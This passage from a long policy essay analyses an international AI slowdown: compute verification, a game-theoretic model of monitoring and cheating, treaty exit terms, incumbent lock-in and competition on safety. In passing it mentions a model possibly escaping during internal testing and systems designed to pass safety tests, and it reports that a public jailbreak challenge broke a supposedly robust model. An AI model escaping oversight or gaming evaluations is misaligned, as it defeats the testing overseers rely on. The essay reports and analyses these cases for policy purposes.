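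| Slow connections between groups of chips | Attempts to connect many chips for training | The physical set-up, but no code | Minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Almost nothing, if the design succeeds | Up to two years of design and testing for one version |
| Protected computing environments for testing models | A developer substituting a different model for the test | The agreed test results | Stronger security and better tests |

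Limiting groups of chips to slow outside connections looks especially practical. The chips in a group of 128 could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer customers' questions in text, which takes little data, but training a large model across many groups would be very inefficient because the groups would have to exchange far more data at every step. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

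None of these methods solves the whole problem. Several facilities with about 5,000 chips each could jointly train a large model, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites. A fixed limit on compute also becomes too lax as training methods improve. Although most of the methods they survey need years of research, Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can make up for missing technology.

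Governments may refuse to give inspectors physical access to data centres. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who sees how a data centre runs might help the other side copy or attack it. Research on privacy-preserving checks could therefore enable agreements that governments would otherwise reject.

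By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, according to the Institute for Progress. It wants companies and the US government to form a consortium that would build test equipment and a complete verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching other teams that do. The institute warns that until verification technology exists, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off more easily than they can judge what it is training. Until then, intelligence agencies would have to monitor compliance using satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

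### Detecting a breach in time to answer it

Arms control negotiators had to consider how long they would have to respond after discovering a breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear forces, and it included detailed rules for verification. A 1989 American assessment, which Gan cites, distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

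With thousands of warheads on each side, a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance, so even a slow response could have been enough. There is less time to respond to a breach of an AI agreement. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed work a year into a joint pause would reach the leader's capability in 8.6 months. If inspectors discovered the breach ten months after work resumed, the leader would already have lost its lead.

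The possible responses to a breach also differ in speed. Sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council could take months and would not stop a training run. Finke mentions a faster option from earlier proposals, in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. Since no such system exists, the main threat against a party that cheats is that the other side will start racing again.

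### What each side would pay for monitoring

Gan uses a game to work out when that threat is enough. In the game, a leading country and a follower have agreed to pause capability research and continue safety research, but either can advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both.

| The country's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

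This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0. The payoffs come from assumptions about what each country values. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and development lowers it by 0.8. When both pause, each gets 90 per cent of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for half of strategic control), minus 0.2, which comes to 2.5.

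Let *C* be the payoff from cooperating (2.5), *T* the payoff from cheating undetected (3.2) and *R* the payoff from a race (1.0). Monitoring produces evidence against a cheat at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months during which a finding still leaves time for an effective answer. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheat caught in time ends up in a race and gets *R*, while one that escapes gets *T*. Cheating does not pay as long as:

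*T* × *e*^(−*mw*) + *R* × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ *C*

Solving this for *m* shows that the least monitoring that deters a breakout is ξ/*w*, where ξ is the natural logarithm of (*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*). With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, the countries need about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough because a country gains only 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

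The countries also have to be willing to accept monitoring, which lowers each one's payoff by η × *m*. Gan sets η at 27. Before monitoring is subtracted, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so the most monitoring either country will accept is (*C* − *R*)/η, or about 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause they need only 0.032, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still better than the 1.0 from racing.

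A shorter window requires more monitoring. The required monitoring reaches the most the parties will pay for at a critical window of *w* = 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, they could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them.

Monitoring at the minimum level makes cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged its chances, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

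### Why growing compute sets a deadline

During the pause, neither country trains a better model, but both keep building data centres. If compute doubles every six months, a secret programme that began two years into the pause would have 16 times as much compute as one that began on the first day, and at the same level of capability its research would go four times as fast. The gap between the two countries' models would be unchanged, but the country that is behind could close it in less than half the time.

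| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed per month | Payoff from cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country would do better to race than to keep paying for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window shrinks to 3.45 months and cooperation can last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. By then the pause has less time left to run than the follower would need to catch up, so the scheduled restart comes before a breakout could succeed. Other changes in Gan's assumptions also move the date:

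| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research and proves it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never |
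| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

An agreement that also limited the growth of compute would leave more time to respond to a breach, which gives negotiators a reason to cover chip production as well as training. Delaying negotiations can also be risky, because a follower that closes the gap in compute leaves the leader less time to react. An agreement that could hold today might therefore not be possible in a few years.

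The dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs, the catastrophe probabilities and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time are also rough judgements. The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank as compute grew, and a 12-month advance by the leader were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

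More basically, the game assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. If all that mattered were who finished first, the leader would have much less to fear from a breakout. The game also assumes that every finding is true. Real inspections could raise a false alarm that restarts the race even though both sides had complied.

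The threat to restart can fail too. In the game, a country that discovers a breach prefers racing, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. But if governments believed a race had an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach, and the follower could cheat without fear of retaliation. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. Governments that fear AI this much would therefore need some other protection for the first six months, such as a way to disable a cheat's data centres.

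Even when the threat works, it does not guarantee an agreement, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to cheat. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any period in the table. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or much slower growth in compute.

### Conditions for ending a slowdown

Governments are more likely to join a slowdown if they know how it might end. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies an achievement that would end the whole agreement. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

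| Treaty | Notice a member had to give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on warships lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| START (1991) | Six months, after extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests | It lasted its full 15 years |
| New START (2010) | Three months, on the same grounds | Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty has since expired |

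An AI agreement could include conditions for raising its limits in steps or ending them. Finke judges possible conditions by whether they reflect the true danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. No condition does well on all four criteria.

| Condition | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
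| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute it | The danger may be as great as before |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Governments can count incidents | Someone who wants the limits to stay could cause an incident, and weaker models may be a poor guide to stronger ones |
| Approval by a council of experts | Experts can weigh real progress in safety | Governments may weigh the risks and benefits differently |
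| Solutions to named research problems | Developers know what to work on | Researchers do not agree on which solutions would be enough |
| A single international AI project | Its members would no longer race one another | Governments may never agree to create something so powerful |

Safety tests can also mislead. Finke describes a system built to resist attempts to obtain harmful answers. In 3,000 hours of paid testing, no tester got harmful answers in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Companies eager to resume development would also have a strong incentive to design systems to pass the test.

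Because nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke would let the parties settle them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Member governments would make the final decision. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

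This protects governments from an organisation they do not trust, but because an extension needs agreement, a government that preferred to race could refuse and wait for the limits to expire. Finke suggests letting a subset of members decide, which would make a veto harder. The limits could instead continue until members agreed to lift them, though some governments might then refuse to join.

Members could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members could leave before it finished building a data centre. If every country able to build frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

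A fixed end date can start the next race before the agreement is over. As Finke points out, developers who expect the limits to expire can use the last months to prepare. They might collect training data, buy chips and design the models they will train as soon as the limits end. Rivals who see this will prepare as well. Battleship building was similar. After the Washington limits lapsed, Britain, Japan and the United States had all started new battleships by the end of 1937.

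The compute accumulated during a pause would make AI development unusually fast once it restarted. In Gan's model, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months at full speed takes less than four months if it begins after a three-year pause, and about one month if compute keeps doubling for five years. Gan still puts the probability of catastrophe at only 2.3 per cent after a three-year mutual pause, because by then safety research has made every later model much less dangerous. If that research were less productive than Gan assumes, developers would have only weeks to notice their mistake. Raising the limits in steps, with inspectors still in place and a safety review before each increase, would give them time to stop again.

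## Judging whom a slowdown leaves ahead

A slowdown that ends safely can still determine who leads afterwards. Lock-in means that the ranking of companies or countries at the start of the slowdown becomes lasting. The amount of lock-in depends on whom the slowdown binds and what form the limit takes.

### Three companies under three limits

Suppose company A has a capability of 100, B has 90 and C has 70, and each normally gains 2 points a month. A is then five months ahead of B and 15 months ahead of C. The table shows where they would stand after a year.

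| Limit | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 114 | 94 | 30 |
| Ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| Equal halt | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| All at half speed | 112 | 102 | 82 | 30 |

The ceiling helps the followers. B draws level with A after five months, and C would do so after 15. The halt helps A, which can sell the best model for another year without having to improve it. Halving everyone's speed also favours A, though less visibly. The gaps in points stay the same, but B needs ten months instead of five to reach A's starting level. If C normally gained 3 points a month, it would overtake A after 30 months at full speed but only after 60 at half speed.

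A ceiling levels the field only if it is at or above the leader's position. With a ceiling of 80, A and B would keep the models they had already trained, and C could never match them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a similar effect, because it would ban even some training runs smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1. Unless governments also withdrew the older models, the owners of those models would have systems that no newcomer could legally build.

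A ceiling on compute is also less strict than a ceiling on capability, because improving methods get more capability from the same compute. If better methods raised the capability possible under the compute ceiling by one point a month, B would take ten months to catch A and C would take 30.

Suppose a fourth company, D, is based abroad and has a capability of 80 and the same normal speed. If a halt covers only A, B and C, D passes B after five months and A after ten. If the halt also covers D, D stays third. Extending a halt to more companies therefore makes lock-in more complete, while a ceiling that covers more companies lets more of them reach the top.

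The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result. Pacing works like a ceiling that rises with safety knowledge, so the rival can catch up, while racing preserves the lead. With the illustrative profits used earlier, a leader that is a year ahead earns 35 per cent more than its rival while they race, but the same once they are pacing level with each other.

### Reordering at the restart

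Chips that companies buy during a halt can change their ranking when it ends. In Gan's model, four times the compute doubles a company's research speed, so nine times as much would triple it. Suppose that during a one-year halt, A buys nothing, B quadruples its compute, and C, which has a rich parent company, increases its compute ninefold.

| Months after the restart | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
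| 0 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 12 | 124 | 138 | 142 |

Within a year of the restart, the ranking has reversed. But A has the best model to sell, so it may find it easiest to raise money. If A quadrupled its compute and the others bought nothing, its lead over B would grow from 10 points to 34 in the same year. A halt of this kind makes companies compete on finance instead of research. Governments could prevent that by also limiting chip purchases, but this would preserve the advantage of whoever had the most chips at the start.

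The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, expects Amodei's slowdown to be a brief pause followed by an acceleration, according to Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c’è la sfida*. If he is right, companies should care at least as much about where they stand when the pause ends as about where they rank during it.

### How a rule can protect incumbents

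Even a limit that lets followers catch up can protect established companies through the rules that come with it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described how an agency can come to serve the industry it regulates, a process called regulatory capture. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that regulators need not be corrupt for this to happen. A rule change may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few companies, which will then work much harder than the public to influence it.

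Compliance costs are the most direct form of protection, because many of them are no lower for a smaller company. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, an average of $200 million a year. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 would have to spend 40 per cent of its revenue to match that. No law requires spending on that scale, but a company that can afford it has less to fear from a demanding standard than one that cannot.

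Licences can keep competitors out altogether. *taxi driver*, by mtslive, compares a strict frontier AI regime with New York's taxi permits, which became almost hereditary. The city capped the number of cabs in 1937, and by 2014 a permit sold for more than $1 million. Most proposals for an AI slowdown have no such cap, but the draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations. Officials who grant approvals can favour the companies they already know.

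A slowdown can also make existing models more profitable. Moški svet's *Skrita igra velikih*, a Slovenian article, argues that slower progress would keep expensive hardware valuable for longer and end the price war, since cheaper competitors could not release comparable models. It cites a Reuters report that OpenAI used up $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion. A company in that position would welcome a year of selling its current models without paying for their successors. This advantage depends on the form of the limit, because under a ceiling B and C would soon have equally good models to sell, and prices could fall further.

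Finally, established companies often help to write the rules. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the institute's Adam Thierer, who has observed that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked in October 2026. In *AI #191*, thezvi called it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would more likely ask for a stronger law, so the leak is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than of a plan to keep competitors out.

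The evaluators may not be fully independent either. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report suggests these ties have not silenced it. A government that made evaluation compulsory would still do well to choose the evaluators itself.

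### The critics and the replies

Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who otherwise share little, as warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, does not believe that current methods will lead to intelligence. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he calls worrying about intelligent AI at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy. He fears instead corporations so powerful that they can defy regulation. On that view, a slowdown would guard against an imaginary danger and leave corporate power in place.

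On his blog, Pluralistic (2025), Doctorow criticizes economists who treat regulatory capture as inevitable and conclude that governments should abolish regulation. He would instead prevent monopolies from becoming more powerful than the state. A government that followed his advice could both limit the pace of AI and break up the companies that dominate it.

Horowitz co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI*, a recorded discussion, he argues that open-source models are critical for security, innovation and competition, and considers what would happen if a handful of frontier companies came to dominate AI. His firm also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models. He has a commercial interest too. An earlier article on the firm's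 website, a16z, said the firm had met thousands of startups building on open-source models, and such companies benefit when someone else gives a good model away.

Both men made these arguments before Amodei published his September essay, but their concern also applies to his plan. ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* noted that a company already at the frontier may gain from rules that make it more expensive for others to catch up, and that Amodei named no product launch that Anthropic would delay. Amodei himself raises the accusation of regulatory capture and replies that Anthropic is trying to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. His reply answers the charge of insincerity, but a sincere proposal can protect incumbents as much as an insincere one.

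Size thresholds are a better answer. Lawfare reported that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should burden small companies less if they are not at the frontier. An exemption would spare most startups, but the companies most likely to displace a leader are B and C, which would probably be too large to qualify. They would then face the full cost just as they became serious competitors. A government could reduce this sudden increase by paying for the evaluators itself, or by charging each company in proportion to its revenue.

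Another answer is to limit only capability research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, recommends that any intervention target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm and, if possible, speed up the use of existing AI. They also want to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. A limit of this kind would leave startups free to build products on existing models. But it would also leave the leaders with more compute to serve customers, which would strengthen their hold on the market. Fist and colleagues also want the government's guidelines to preserve the commercial viability of AI companies, which may be necessary to win the companies' support but also protects them.

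Fist and colleagues also ask frontier companies to publish more about how AI progress works, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. This could help followers, though probably not by much. The researchers expect most frontier companies to know the general findings already, and would let them keep important breakthroughs secret.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured how a demanding regulation affected competition in another industry. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and many of them collect personal data. The researchers recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites before and after that date.

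A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for European visitors, and were more likely to keep the largest vendors than the small ones. Market concentration rose by 17 per cent. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the market shares. It can rise even when every vendor loses business. Suppose one vendor serves 60 websites and two others serve 20 each. If the first drops to 54 and the others to 15 each, the market shrinks by 16 per cent but the index rises by about 8 per cent.

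Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, the overall fall in vendor use and rise in concentration had both disappeared, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

This is good evidence that regulation can favour large companies even without a licence or a deal with the regulator. Website owners were worried about liability and seem to have trusted big vendors more. Businesses that buy AI might do the same if a new law made them responsible for their suppliers. The study also suggests that the effect can be brief, but seven months is too short to show what happens to companies that investors abandon in the meantime.

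The result is much weaker evidence about a limit on pace. The GDPR applied to vendors of every size and did not stop Google or Facebook from improving their products. Most proposals for an AI slowdown exempt small developers and bind the leaders most tightly, so the burden would fall mainly on the companies that the GDPR helped. The study also counted how many websites used each vendor and did not measure profits or the ability to develop new technology. A legislator can therefore use the study to judge the paperwork that accompanies a slowdown, but the three-company example is a better guide to the limit itself, even though its numbers are invented.

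### Two classes of states

Countries behind in AI have seen powerful states freeze a ranking before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of its civilian nuclear materials.

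In return, the treaty promised these countries that members would help one another use nuclear energy peacefully and that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons. India, which first tested a device in 1974, has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear power has signed it.

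Even so, about 190 states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. States can evidently accept an unequal agreement if they fear the alternative enough. According to Finke, they were willing to accept unprecedented inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Few governments fear AI as much yet. An AI agreement would also require states to give up more, because a country can grow rich without nuclear weapons but may struggle to do so without advanced AI.

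A global halt to AI development would divide states in much the same way, with the date of the halt in place of 1 January 1967. China would remain about six months behind the United States, and most other countries would have no frontier developer at all. A ceiling on AI capabilities at the American level would let China catch up, perhaps in about a year if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right. The two governments therefore have good reason to want different kinds of slowdown, which negotiators could miss if they treat "a slowdown" as a single option.

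Amodei's plan does little to reassure China, because he treats protecting the American lead as a condition of slowing down, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). His proposed limits on chip sales and distillation would close the main routes by which a follower catches up. Anthropic says people linked to Alibaba attempted distillation in 151 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto. The newspaper speaks for an interested party, but a Chinese official could reach the same conclusion without reading it.

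### What the states behind could get in return

Leading states could compensate the others with money, access to AI models or the means to build their own. Amodei suggested something like offering access in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI and then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

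This offer, like the access to AI infrastructure in the draft treaty, leaves the leader in control. A country that uses a foreign model over the internet can lose access as soon as it disagrees with the supplier. Giving it the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, would solve that problem, because nobody can take back a copy. But the country could then modify the model, and it could also use chips supplied for running models to help train new ones. Nuclear cooperation had the same weakness. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

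Joint ownership would make an offer harder to withdraw. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI methods, wants an international consortium to produce safe and open AI as a "digital public good", according to Doctorow, who shared a stage with him. Countries that helped govern such a project would also share its results. But they would have to agree on what it may build, which could be as difficult as agreeing on the slowdown.

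O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. The promise costs a company little while such profits remain unlikely, so this is the best time to ask for one. But the promise would pay nothing during a slowdown, when the countries that had agreed to wait would be losing the most. None of these offers is part of the current talks between the United States and China.

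### Concentration of power without a slowdown

Letting the race continue would not keep power dispersed. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic already dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. The two companies reached that position without any rule to protect them. Their lead could grow faster as AI takes over more of the research. If A, B and C each improved by 2 per cent a month instead of 2 points, the gap between A and C would grow from 30 points to 38 in a year. The gap would grow even faster if better models also raised the rate of improvement.

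In the extreme case, a single company or government controls superintelligence and nobody else has it. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, an interview with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Greenberg (2026) raises the prospect of an unprecedented concentration of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for lasting dominance, but a race gives the leader a strong incentive to test whether it is. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Doctorow's 2026 book, argues that his worries about who controls AI are among the reasons for caution. The reviewer finds him weakest when he treats those worries as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

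A slowdown also concentrates power, but in whoever sets and enforces the limit. An official who can halt a company's training can also use that power to reward friends. An expiry date, published decisions and a right of appeal to the courts would make this harder, and voters can replace a government that abuses its position. Legislators can also reduce the advantages that a slowdown gives incumbents, for example by lowering the cost of compliance or splitting up a dominant company. They might have no such power over the winner of an unrestrained race, so it is reasonable to accept some lock-in to avoid that outcome. A ceiling is still better than a halt wherever letting the followers catch up would add little danger.

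## Keeping companies competing on safety

A slowdown may also weaken companies' reasons to make their AI safer. Suppose two companies can each go beyond a common safety standard at a cost of 10, and a company that does so alone takes customers worth 15 from the other. Each does better by exceeding the standard, whatever the other does. So both exceed it, neither gains customers, and each is 10 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies would prefer to agree to do no more than the standard requires, but the public is better protected if they don't.

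Companies that meet to agree on pace could make this second agreement at the same meetings. Gan notes that the signatories of the White House Accord have already said they will meet regularly to set safety standards. A single standard can also reduce the number of methods that companies try. If five companies each try a different method with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if all five use the same method.

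The opposite worry is that competition for speed draws effort away from safety. In one week of 2026, Anthropic used only about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety, according to figures cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Both worries can be right, because companies may compete on the kinds of safety that customers notice and neglect dangers that customers cannot see.

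### When car makers agreed not to compete

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces air pollution. Under a 1955 agreement they shared patents on such equipment without royalties, so a company that invented a better device gained no advantage. According to the complaint, the car makers could have fitted a valve that recycles engine fumes to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, the car makers had exhaust controls ready for their 1966 models.

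If the allegations were true, people outside California got cleaner cars at least a year later than they could have. The companies settled before trial, in the autumn of 1969, without admitting wrongdoing. They accepted a ban on agreements to delay pollution controls and had to license the shared patents to others without royalties.

In the second case, the European Commission decided on 8 July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Their cars injected AdBlue, a urea solution, to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance between refills. From June 2009 to October 2014 they let one another know that none would aim to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, according to Competition Intelligence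 (2021), a blog on competition law.

Car buyers lost the chance to choose a cleaner diesel. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Volkswagen and BMW paid €875 million between them, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The companies defended the smaller tanks as part of a plan for convenient refilling, and BMW called the case "uncharted territory for antitrust law", CarExpert reported. The case was the first in which the Commission treated collusion to limit technical development as a cartel, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*.

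The German car makers limited a technology that reduces harm, whereas a cap on AI capability would limit the source of the danger. The nearest equivalent for cars would be an agreement to stop raising their top speed. But if AI companies agreed to run no more safety tests than a standard required, they would be doing much the same as the car makers.

The Commission's decision also shows how rivals may cooperate. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) explains that the Commission did not penalize the companies for standardizing the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid or jointly developing dosing software. AI companies could similarly share testing software, as long as each remained free to do more than the others and to tell customers about the difference.

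### Whether AI companies compete on safety now

The best evidence that companies compete on safety is that they copy one another. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In 2026 Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators and Altman matched the promise within days, although OpenAI's evaluators then got less freedom than an employee has.

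Copying can also lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

There is less evidence about customers. In a 2024 survey of American businesses by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 46 per cent of those that had switched models gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than gave price or performance. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and "security and safety" includes protecting a customer's own data. Businesses can detect whether a model leaks their files, but they have no way of knowing whether the next model might escape during internal testing.

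Outside ratings could make such dangers more visible. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter, asks experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |

Companies' grades differ, and two of the leading companies moved closer to the top one, but the grades don't show that competition caused the improvement or that a low grade loses a company business. No company got higher than a D in either edition for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. METR has since published a report on risks at several companies, but it gives no numerical risk estimates, as the AI Futures Project points out, so it is hard to use as a ranking.

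The companies' own accounts are weaker evidence. Amodei's company benefits from his story about recruits who choose a careful employer, and OpenAI itself ran the test in which Astra behaved better than its predecessor. The evidence as a whole suggests that companies compete somewhat over published policies and over the safety that customers can see. It gives little reason to think that they compete to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a slowdown may destroy less of that kind of competition than its critics fear.

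### Requiring safety without limiting speed

A government could try to avoid the problem by requiring more safety research and leaving companies free to race. Gan's model of three companies suggests that they would use part of the added safety to go faster. The table shows what happens when a rule sets the share of compute that every company must devote to safety.

| Required safety share | Capability research share when companies race | Probability of catastrophe when they race | Probability under a common limit on pace |
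|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When companies do more safety research, each further month of delay removes less danger. Each company then gains less by waiting, while the prize for arriving first is as large as before, so they all speed up. Gan's other figures imply that a 25 per cent safety share would have lowered the probability of catastrophe to about 46 per cent if the companies had stayed at 50 per cent. The faster race therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. It would probably cancel more if companies could go faster still, but at 75 per cent they have no compute left for customers.

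Better safety research also leads companies to speed up. If they learned 25 per cent more from each month of it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 per cent once they had sped up. Competition to find better safety methods would therefore achieve less without a limit on pace.

By the same calculations, if a common rule made companies complacent and their safety research a quarter less productive, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent, with the pace adjusted to compensate. That is still far below the 75 per cent in the race. The lost productivity would matter more if a foreign rival prevented companies from waiting longer to make up for it. Gan also assumes a fixed amount of safety research, so the model cannot show how much rivalry adds to it.

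### Where the freed compute should go

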